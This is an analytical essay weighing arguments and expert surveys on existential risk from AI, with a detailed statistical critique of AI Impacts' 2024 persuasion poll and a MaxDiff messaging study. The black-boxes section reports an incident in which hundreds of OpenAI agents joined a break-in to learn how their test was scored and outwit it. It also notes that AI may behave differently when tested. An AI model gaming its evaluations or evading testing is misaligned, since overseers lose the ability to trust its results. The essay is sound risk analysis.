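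Headlines about catastrophic AI risk often don't distinguish it from existential risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning in between. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and most often named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns. However, the study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths (roughly one person in eight thousand), over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

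The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that experts gave much lower probabilities to larger harms. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which could still leave over seven billion people alive, the figure was 1% if AI progress was slow up to 2030 and 5% if it was rapid.

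Anyone who argues that catastrophic tools could cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors. One answer is a deliberate campaign that continues until nobody is left. Few human groups would want that, but an AI system with its own goal might. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton had something like this in mind when he listed "very nasty viruses" among the ways AI could get rid of people. But this is the argument from competent non-aligned agents, with a virus as the weapon. Without such an agent, the tools argument makes a good case for mass death but a much weaker one for extinction.

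### People with very different ideals

A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might all vote for the same hospital budget. In AI Impacts' example, the three have almost unlimited power, and one fills the world with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, another returns it to nature, and the third builds magnificent churches. Each might regard the other two futures as a terrible loss. AI Impacts calls this the argument from human non-alignment:

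1. People who broadly agree about what is good in today's world might, with much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic.
2. AI may give some people or groups the power to bring about the future they would choose.
3. That may be catastrophic by the values of most other people.

The argument undermines one reassurance about AI goals. Grace argued in 2022 that an AI with values inside the human range would be no worse, on average, than another person in charge. But if human values diverge as much as the argument claims, another person in charge could be a catastrophe too. AI Impacts lists Grace among the people who have probably endorsed the argument.

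People might agree more after long reflection, which would shrink the problem. A harder objection is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people. Defenders can answer that a ruler with older technology still needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, whereas a ruler with sufficiently capable AI systems might not need them. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave roughly a 25% chance that, after rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

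That forecast, though, is about a familiar kind of bad government, which is very different from somebody remaking the world around an ideal. The argument also depends on how existential risk is defined. If one group controls the future forever, most people have lost control of it, but some humans still have it. A respondent could therefore accept every premise and still reasonably say that this isn't an existential risk.

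### Loss of control through speed

The game Tetris gets faster until the player can't keep up. AI Impacts thinks something similar could happen to society:

1. AI will bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could move so fast that people have practically no say in them.
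4. If people don't take part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad for them.

The argument from speed requires only that decisions become urgent before anyone understands them. It doesn't require people to hand control to machines, or machines to have better judgment than people.

The premise about rapid change has gained support in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which examines whether AI that helps to build AI will speed up progress, collects the evidence. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, although this is probably too high, according to the paper. In an April comparison of research decisions, the same model did better than humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal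 coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

These figures show that AI contributes to AI research, but they come largely from the companies themselves, and a contribution doesn't have to grow into a runaway process. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that propose and test improvements to themselves. Such programs exist, but their existence alone doesn't show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way. Researchers also disagree about how explosive the growth could be. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies.

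The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought rapid change makes catastrophe more likely, and optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. But this difference can't be attributed to speed alone, because the experts may have been responding to what the systems could do. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

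AI Impacts objects that the pace at which humans can participate isn't fixed, because AI will help people keep up. A minister with a good AI system could read a thousand-page report in an afternoon. But some things take time for other reasons. Voters need to see the effects of a policy before they can judge it, and rival governments need years to learn to trust each other.

People can also deliberately slow events down, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after a crash. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, so governments can act on particular systems, but those models had already been released. How often people could use such measures would depend heavily on whether they could get their competitors to slow down too.

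### Multi-agent dynamics

AI Impacts presents an argument from competition that has two premises and no stated conclusion: competition can produce results that every competitor dislikes, and AI will make the relevant competitions more intense. It introduces the argument with the example of rabbits in Australia, which bred until the government stepped in and killed many of them, a result no rabbit would have chosen. The harm can come gradually, as whatever behaviour survives best spreads, or in a crisis where well-meaning parties each find that their safest move endangers everyone, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century.

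The main objection is that AI could make the world's many competitions either more or less dangerous. It might, for example, help governments check that others are keeping to an arms treaty.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", the International Business Times reports. If he is right, good intentions inside an AI company won't do much to protect anyone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly disagrees. He thinks the companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and says they could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

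In a true multi-agent trap, a company that stops only makes room for a less careful one. If Irving is right, some of the danger comes instead from ordinary decisions that executives could reverse. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on 12 September for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, which at least shows that rivals can say they want the same thing. A long slowdown by one company while the others carried on would be stronger evidence against a trap.

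Competition explains why people might take a risk they would rather avoid, but not what the risk is. I expect the argument to be useful mostly as support for other arguments, since a company under pressure may deploy agents before it understands them or hand decisions to AI because its competitors have.

### Powerful black boxes

People usually understand roughly how their technology works, because they design it part by part. AI developers instead start with a random system and modify it over and over in the direction of the behaviour they want. AI Impacts builds an argument on this difference:

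1. So far, humans have developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers don't understand the mechanisms that their AI systems end up using.
3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences.
4. If such systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

Medicine is the closest comparison. Doctors often don't know exactly why a drug works, so they test it on a few volunteers before giving it to millions. Without these tests, patients would often die by accident.

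But examples from medicine also weaken the argument from opacity. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody worked out its main mechanism, and farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Trial and error can work very well with something opaque, provided that the errors are small and visible. The main disagreement is whether AI's errors will be. They might stay hidden during testing, because an AI system, unlike a drug, may be able to tell when somebody is testing it and behave differently.

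The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports the premise about undesired consequences. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how their test was scored and to outwit it. OpenAI had not asked for this. But the harm was limited, and AI Impacts also objects that opacity may make AI more dangerous without making the harm large enough to threaten humanity. To show a risk on that scale, the argument needs a further claim about what the systems could do, which usually comes from the arguments about agents.

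### Large impacts

Another AI Impacts page lists large impacts and expert opinion as general evidence, meaning evidence that doesn't point to a specific scenario. The argument from large impacts is that AI will have very large effects on human society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. The list gives the example of Columbus's voyage of 1492, which changed many aspects of life on two continents, disastrously for a great many people in the Americas.

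AI Impacts objects that "large impacts" is too vague to test. Electricity production has enormous effects, at least compared with switching it all off, but nobody treats electricity companies as an existential risk. "AI" also covers a large bundle of technologies, and any large bundle will have large effects. A similar difficulty came up on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where some experts attributed a high share of all catastrophic risk to AI because they thought it was becoming involved in so much that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. On that view, a future pandemic might count as an AI catastrophe merely because a laboratory had used AI.

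The argument from large impacts still gives a modest reason for caution about something new and poorly understood. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) defends such caution against people who dismiss the danger as too improbable or too distant. It cites Stuart Russell's comparison with a driver who heads for a cliff and trusts that the car will run out of petrol first. The comparison is fair for someone who already sees a specific danger, but it is less persuasive to a sceptic who asks what the danger is, because the argument from large impacts doesn't identify one.

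### What the experts estimate

The argument from expert opinion avoids that question by relying on people who have presumably thought about it, including AI researchers, skilled forecasters and specialists in AI risk. Their median estimates of the risk are often substantial, such as 5%.

AI Impacts itself runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The general question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

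The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, gives the main figures. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

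The median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump this far when a few respondents change their minds. It barely reached 10%, since only 51% of respondents gave that answer or higher. The change in the median is therefore poor evidence that researchers' fear of AI has doubled.

Some people in the field give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%. Irving compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Others describe the risk without numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

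| Source | Who | Outcome and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, any date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, any date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
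| | The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 10% |
| IDM | An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction from AI, this century | Near 3% |
| Los Angeles Times | Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction, within a decade | Over 10% |
| International Business Times | Hinton, September 2026 | Extinction, within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
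| SMARTmania | Irving, 2026 | Extinction, no date given | About 50% |

The 10% figures in the table have very different meanings. The median researcher in the 2024 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment at any date. Hubinger and Hinton gave a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years, which is a far stronger claim. Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

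### Bias and framing

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for framing its questions in a way that promotes the idea of existential risk. It also linked concern about that risk to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of the people invited had responded, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation.

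Grace answers such charges in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question, the median would still be 5%. Perhaps her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a strong interest in the subject.

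These replies make it hard to believe that a few activists produced the result. They don't rule out a moderate bias, because nobody knows what the people who never responded think. In the fourth survey, the response rate fell to 10%. The 51% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more come to about 760 people, or just under 4% of the 19,874 addresses that received an invitation. Applying the 51% to everyone invited assumes that the people who didn't respond would have answered similarly. Some of the bias may also have lowered the risk estimates, because in 2023 researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates when they did.

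Framing seems to be the more serious problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists large framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The definitions differ a little, but the difference seems too small to justify a 56-year gap.

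Answers to the extinction questions show a smaller inconsistency. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. The median answer was 10% for catastrophe from human inability to control AI, but 5% for catastrophe from AI advances in general. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

In another study, which Grace discusses, respondents first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, as far as she knows, and that people who meant a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar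 or slightly higher numbers. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that many researchers see a real danger, but it gives much less reason to care whether the figure is 5% or 10%. Grace says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

### Whether expert belief is extra evidence

AI Impacts objects that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none has shown any with speculative events more than five years away. Grace replies in the FAQ that the guesses are still informative. People often used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax if it had been true. The surveys show that it is false, because a few hundred worried researchers are enough to disprove it.

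Expert opinion may count for less with someone who already knows the experts' reasons. Suppose an engineer tells her friend that a bridge is unsafe because one of its supports is cracked. He checks and finds that the crack is a line of paint. Her warning should now count for very little, since he has checked the thing it depended on. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more generally in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, that once you know an argument in full, the standing of the person who made it should matter much less. On this view, a reader who has studied the other nine arguments and then raises her p(doom) again because experts believe them is counting the same evidence twice.

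But she rarely knows everything the experts know. If the crack is real, the engineer is still better than her friend at judging whether it is dangerous. AI researchers may have seen unpublished results, or have a sense of how training goes wrong that they can't easily put into words. Yudkowsky himself allowed for some of this. How much weight expert opinion deserves depends on whether the expertise fits the question. Years of building models probably help researchers judge whether developers can control them, but help much less in judging whether governments would respond in time.

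Experts also learn from each other, so if a thousand of them respond to a survey, their answers aren't a thousand independent judgments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme case. It put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the median answer was 10%, the same as the median among human researchers in the fourth survey. These answers shouldn't be counted as 241 more expert opinions, because, according to the paper, they probably reflect the training data, including published polls of experts, and choices that developers made in aligning the models. Human researchers have also read many of the same books and blog posts as their colleagues, and some have read the earlier surveys.

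Expert belief is therefore still some evidence for a reader who knows the arguments, but weaker evidence than it is for a reader who doesn't. For instance, if a researcher's belief rests on the second species argument, it adds little for a reader who has already found a flaw in that argument.

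## Polls that show people one argument and then ask again

In 2024 AI Impacts tested ten arguments for AI existential risk on members of the American public. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising their estimates of the risk, less effective even than a text about music included as a control. This is surprising, because the argument from expert opinion ought to work best on people who have never studied the other nine.

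Katja Grace and Nathan Young published the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on 4 September 2024. They wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince a wide range of people. The first answers confused them, and they ended up running four rounds. They call the poll small and scrappy, and say they did no careful analysis or error checking.

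### What each person did

About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts found them through Positly, an online recruitment platform run by Clearer Thinking, and as far as Grace remembered it selected them only for being in America. Without quotas for age, education or politics, such a sample may not resemble the country. Each person went through these steps:

1. They gave a p(doom).
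2. They read one of eleven texts, ten of them real arguments and one the control.
3. They said whether they understood the text and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5.
4. They gave their p(doom) again and could add further thoughts.

The p(doom) question began with a condition, "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology", and asked people how likely they thought it was that this "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Because of the condition, someone who thought such technology was centuries away could still answer 50%. The question also had no end date, and people could interpret "substantially disempowered" in very different ways.

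### Most people gave the same answer twice

Before people read anything, their mean p(doom) was 24% and their median was 11%. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer after reading, 20% gave a higher answer and 15% gave a lower one. For the ten real arguments, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

Roughly 325 people gave the same answer both times, 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If everyone who moved had chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. So the poll gives some evidence that people moved up more often than down, but it falls a little short of the usual 5% threshold.

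It's unclear why the 325 didn't change their answers. Some had probably heard the argument before, some may have rejected it, and others may have felt they should stick to a number they had typed two minutes earlier. The texts were also very short if they resembled the published summaries, which are two to four numbered lines each. Nobody read more than one, so the poll didn't measure what a second or third argument would have added.

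The written comments make the participants who changed their probability hard to interpret too. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%, and explained that most people feel AI will be good for future technology. AI Impacts says that such combinations were common and often made little sense if the changes in probability were meaningful. They can also distort an average, since in a group of 45 readers one fall of 26 points lowers the mean by about 0.6 points, nearly half the average rise in the whole main round.

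### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

People answered the p(doom) question by typing into a text box, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. The format affected their starting answers and how often they changed them.

Respondents who used a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace's explanation is that it's hard to hit the same number again if you don't remember it. Someone who set the slider to 31% and then to 28% may not have changed her mind. Researchers could remove this noise by showing the first answer next to the second question, but that would probably make people more reluctant to change it.

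Buttons have the opposite problem, because a reader who goes from 6% to 24% stays on the same button and the poll records no change. So Grace expected fewer changes with buttons than with the text box, and was surprised to find about the same number.

People also gave substantially lower starting answers with buttons than with an empty box. Young suggests that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agrees. This seems right, because people get no hint from an empty box about what a normal answer is, and many who feel unsure will type 50 or 20 before they think of 0.5. When they see a button for "less than 1%", they can infer that the researchers consider such a low answer reasonable.

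To combine the three formats, AI Impacts had to turn each button into a single number, and it used something like the geometric mean of the button's range (the square root of the product of the two endpoints). The 1–5% button then counts as about 2.2% and the 5–25% button as about 11.2%. A reader who moves from the first button to the second adds about nine points to the total, even if her own estimate only rose from 4% to 6%.

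The figure of 11.2% is also very close to the poll's median of 11%, and few people would type 11 into a box. If AI Impacts converted the starting answers in the same way, the median respondent may have pressed the 5–25% button, in which case we know only that the median was between 5% and 25%. A few very high answers may have raised the mean to 24%. Neither number is a good estimate of what Americans believed in 2024, let alone now.

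### Adding counterarguments reversed the direction

In the first round, people were much more likely to lower their p(doom) than to raise it, often while saying that the argument was fairly compelling. Grace and Young eventually attributed this to the counterarguments they had listed under each argument. They removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and p(doom) then went up overall. Among the 40 people who read an argument with its counterarguments, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it.

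Forty people is a small group, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If the 28 who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about once in eighty tries. The main weakness is that AI Impacts compared different rounds instead of assigning counterarguments at random within one round. Anything else that changed between rounds, such as who signed up that day, could account for part of the difference. I still think the counterarguments probably caused it, because the gap is large and the explanation is simple.

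People's estimates ended up lower than they began, though an argument followed by a good rebuttal might be expected to leave them about where they were. The counterarguments came last, so they may have been freshest in people's minds. Or readers may have learned something from the exchange. Suppose a woman has a p(doom) of 20% because she has heard that scientists are worried and assumes they have strong reasons. If she then reads what looks like one of those reasons, in three lines and with an obvious flaw, she could sensibly conclude that the case is weaker than she had supposed.

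One reader of the post found it embarrassing that counterarguments could so dramatically reverse the effect, and proposed following each one with a reply. This might reverse the effect again, but the reader's more optimistic guess was that it would mostly cancel the effect of merely seeing a counterargument and leave the effect of the argument itself. AI Impacts could test this by randomly assigning people to read the argument alone, the argument with a counterargument, or the argument with a counterargument and a reply. A fourth group could read only the counterargument, to check whether it lowers p(doom) even without the argument it responds to.

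The quality of the counterarguments doesn't seem to have mattered much. A commenter on the LessWrong version of AI Impacts' list found its counterarguments "consistently bad" and supplied stronger ones. If the poll's counterarguments were similar, objections that a well-informed reader thought weak were enough to change the direction of the shift in public opinion. This is a serious problem for campaigners, because people who hear an argument in ordinary life usually hear an objection soon afterwards.

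### The argument about music

AI Impacts introduced the control text with the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. But the text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

Respondents rated the control, a text that gave no reason for alarm, the third most compelling of the eleven texts. It was also the third worst at raising p(doom), ahead of two of the ten real arguments. AI Impacts concludes that the control looked a lot like the other arguments overall, which it calls a bit of a blow to the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise.

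That conclusion is probably too pessimistic about the ratings. People rated how compelling the argument was, and the question didn't add "as a reason to expect a catastrophe". Many people would find it quite convincing that AI will change how music is made, especially in 2024, when anyone could generate a song from a line of text. Someone who gave the control a four may have understood it and answered the question literally. The p(doom) question doesn't have this ambiguity, and the control ranked near the bottom on it, as it should.

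All eleven texts had mean ratings between 2 and 3, so the highest and lowest were less than one point apart. AI Impacts says the ratings seemed related to the changes in p(doom), but not closely. A loose relation is about what one would expect from ratings this close together, whatever people thought of the arguments.

The control also gives an estimate of how far people's answers shift without a real reason, for instance because they place the slider imprecisely. The 1.3-point rise for the real arguments has not been adjusted for that shift, so it could overstate or understate the arguments' effect.

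### Which arguments raised p(doom) most

AI Impacts reports how the texts compared in raising p(doom):

| Position | Texts |
|---|---|
| Top | Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, loss of control through speed |
| Next | Second species, competent non-aligned agents, loss of control through inferiority |
| Near the bottom | Powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics, the control about music |
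| Last | Expert opinion |

Grace and Young say the top three arguments are about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the next three are about bad new agents. The pattern is appealing because people already know that rulers abuse power and that weapons spread, so they can accept the first three arguments with fewer new beliefs. To accept the argument about agents, they have to believe that software will have goals of its own and will pursue them against human wishes.

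Multi-agent dynamics is an exception to this pattern. It is about competition, which is as normal a human process as any, yet it came near the bottom. It may have done badly because its summary has no conclusion and never mentions a disaster that AI would cause. But then the quality of the writing might also explain other places in the ranking. The summary of catastrophic tools, for instance, ends with the flat statement that AI development poses an existential risk to humanity. AI Impacts tested only one wording of each argument, and another could have done better or worse.

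### Why expert opinion might have come last

Grace found the result for expert opinion interesting because people constantly cite experts in public to justify concern about the risk. The CAIS statement, with its long list of signatures, is an example.

The most likely explanation is that most respondents learned from the text that experts were less worried than they themselves were. On the AI Impacts list, this argument gives 5% as an example of a median expert estimate, and the blog version gives a range of 0.4% to 5%. Before reading it, the median respondent had answered 11%, and the mean answer was 24%.

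A reader of the post suggested a version of this account in which people first report a higher p(doom) than they really hold, and then shift it towards the example they are given. The reader doubted that the median person really expects a one-in-nine chance of extinction, because the world would look different if they did. Psychologists call the shift anchoring, a pull towards a number someone has just seen, which can happen even when the number is irrelevant.

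Even a weak pull towards 5% would be enough to put expert opinion far below the other arguments, whose average rise was a little over one point. If everyone moved a tenth of the way from their own figure towards 5%, someone at 1% would go up to 1.4% and someone at 60% would come down to 54.5%. Since the mean is 24%, the average would fall by 1.9 points.

Besides anchoring, ordinary deference to people who know more could cause this. If you accept the text's claim that AI researchers and forecasters are best placed to judge the risk, and you learn that they say 5%, you ought to move towards 5%. Under this interpretation, the text was very good at persuading readers of what the experts actually thought. It looks like a failure only because AI Impacts was counting upward movement.

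An experiment with two groups could separate these explanations. One group would read that experts say 5%, and the other would see the same number in an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the share of songs that AI helped to write. If p(doom) fell equally in both groups, people were responding to the number and not to the experts. Under either explanation, people who started below 5% should have raised their estimates. Anyone with the individual answers could check this, though only a dozen or so of the about 45 readers might have started that low.

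If this account is right, an updated text should pull estimates down less, because it would cite the 10% median from AI Impacts' fourth survey of researchers, which is very close to the respondents' own median. A text that named worried scientists without giving a figure might do better still. The poll therefore gives campaigners a reason not to tell people that experts put the risk at 5%, but little reason to avoid mentioning experts.

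### How much of the ranking could be luck

Five hundred people spread over eleven texts comes to about 45 readers per text. Whether that is enough depends on how widely their changes vary, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation. If it was 15 points, an assumption, the uncertainty in the difference between two texts is

standard error = 15 × √(2/45) ≈ 3.2 points.

The effects of two texts would have to differ by more than six points for the gap to be clearly larger than chance would produce. The average real argument raised p(doom) by 1.3 points, so most of the true differences between arguments are probably much smaller than six points.

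The published results are consistent with an assumed standard deviation of about 15 points for the changes, but don't establish it. The share of people who went up was about 5 percentage points larger than the share who went down, and the average change across everyone was a rise of 1.3 points. If upward and downward moves were equally large, each must have been about 26 points, because 5% of 26 is 1.3. With 35% of people moving that far and the rest not moving, the standard deviation would be about 15 points. But if people who went up moved by 14 points and people who went down moved by 10, the average rise would be the same and the standard deviation would be only about 7 points.

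To plan a better poll, a researcher picks the smallest difference worth finding and the chance she wants of finding it, which is called the power. For 80% power and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of readers needed per text is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)².

For a difference of 3 points the requirements are as follows.

| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error of a difference with 45 readers per text | Readers needed per text | Readers needed for 11 texts |
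|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 1.6 points | about 100 | about 1,100 |
| 10 points | 2.1 points | about 170 | about 1,900 |
| 15 points | 3.2 points | about 390 | about 4,300 |
| 20 points | 4.2 points | about 700 | about 7,700 |

AI Impacts would have needed more than twice as many people even on the most generous assumption, and nearly nine times as many at 15 points.

Small groups also produce rankings that look meaningful even when the texts don't differ in effect. If all eleven texts had exactly the same effect and the standard deviation was 15, chance alone would typically put about seven points between the top text and the bottom one. Of the 55 possible pairs of texts, two or three would usually pass the 5% test by accident. Only about 45 people read the control, a text about music, so the standard error of the gap between it and all ten real arguments together is about 2.3 points.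 That is too large for the poll to show whether the arguments did better than the control.

So it would be a mistake to use this poll to choose the argument from human non-alignment over the second species argument. The best-supported finding is that the average effect was small. On the 15-point assumption, the true average rise is probably between zero and 2.7 points. It is also unlikely that any one of the ten arguments produced a very large rise. Ten averages with a mean of 1.3 add up to only 13 points, so a very large rise from one argument would have left almost nothing for the rest, unless several of them had a negative effect.

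The bottom of the ranking may also be informative. Grace and Young say that the arguments they considered worst (black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics) did roughly worst. If the ten real arguments were ranked at random, any three picked beforehand would all land in the bottom four only about one time in thirty. That would be fairly good evidence if they had written down their choice before seeing the results, but they mention no such record, and it's easy to believe afterwards that you expected what happened.

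The result for expert opinion is harder to judge. Some text had to come last, and readers of the post easily explained why it was this one. But their explanation relies on numbers that AI Impacts had put in the text and collected from respondents before the ranking existed, and it predicts a fall as well as a low rank, so I find it more believable than the explanations for the top-ranked texts.

### Votes from readers who chose to take part

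Three weeks before these results appeared, AI Impacts published the ten arguments on its blog, with a poll under each. Readers of LessWrong, a forum that has discussed AI risk for many years, could also vote on whether they found each argument compelling. They voted by reacting to ten comments, one for each argument, using four options copied from the blog.

Expert opinion did badly here too, ranking as the least compelling argument. This surprised one LessWrong reader, who thought it looked obviously good and asked what others disliked about it. One person replied that AI experts had a poor record and had mostly dismissed the prospect of AGI. Another said that expert opinion is an argument for people who aren't particularly informed, and becomes an appeal to authority for everyone else. A third pointed out that something other than expert belief must have persuaded the experts themselves.

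None of these reasons is related to the 5% figure. The argument about experts came last in both polls, but the two results don't confirm each other, because the public lowered its estimates after reading it, while LessWrong readers said they didn't find it compelling. Many of those readers already knew the other nine arguments, so they had little use for a summary of what other people thought.

The voters were also a very different group, since they had chosen to read a long post about existential risk and then to vote on it. Polls on copies of the post didn't work on Substack, which hosts the blog, so anyone who found the post elsewhere had to go to AI Impacts' own page to vote. One LessWrong commenter asked why AI Impacts was testing its message there, since LessWrong readers were presumably not the audience it wanted to reach.

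Still, reader votes have an advantage over the poll because a voter could judge all ten arguments. A generous reader and a harsh one could then agree about which was best. In the poll, a different group of 45 people read each text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the text from differences between the groups. But everyone on the forum judged each argument just after reading several others and the objections to them. They also didn't give a p(doom) before and after, so we can't tell from the votes whether an argument changed anyone's mind.

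The list limited what people could vote for. One LessWrong reader was concerned about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why very well, and voted for "you're not done finding arguments". When asked what was missing, the reader mentioned that AI might become persuasive enough to take over institutions, and that recent progress had been hard to predict. A poll with ten fixed options would count this reader as someone the arguments had failed to convince.

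## Forced-choice tests and focus groups

The AI Impacts poll had only about 45 readers for each text, too few to rank the arguments reliably. Maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) collects more data from each respondent, because almost everyone judges almost every message, usually more than once. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public over AI, ran a MaxDiff test in October 2025 with an agency, Blue State, and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about jobs did best at making people want to act and messages about existential risk did worst.

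The survey covered 1,063 Americans, recruited through five online panels and questioned on 20 and 21 October. Their answers were weighted by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

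### From choices to scores

Suppose a respondent sees messages A, B, C and D, and picks A as best and D as worst. We know that she prefers A to the other three, and both B and C to D. Of the six possible pairs, only B and C remain unranked. Fifteen such questions give 75 comparisons per person, though some pairs come up more than once. A rating scale can reveal much less, since a polite respondent may give every message four out of five.

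The simplest score for a message is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown.

The score runs from −1, if people pick the message as worst every time they see it, to +1, if they always pick it as best. With 1,063 people, 15 questions and four messages per question, the messages were shown 63,780 times in total, or about 3,540 times each. The counts in this table are invented to illustrate how the score behaves.

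| Message | Picked best | Picked worst | Picked neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1,240 | 532 | 1,768 | +0.20 |
| Divisive | 1,500 | 1,500 | 540 | 0 |
| Ignored | 300 | 300 | 2,940 | 0 |
| Unpopular | 400 | 1,462 | 1,678 | −0.30 |

The divisive message and the ignored one get the same score. A campaigner would treat them very differently, though, because the divisive one might work well on half the public if she could identify that half.

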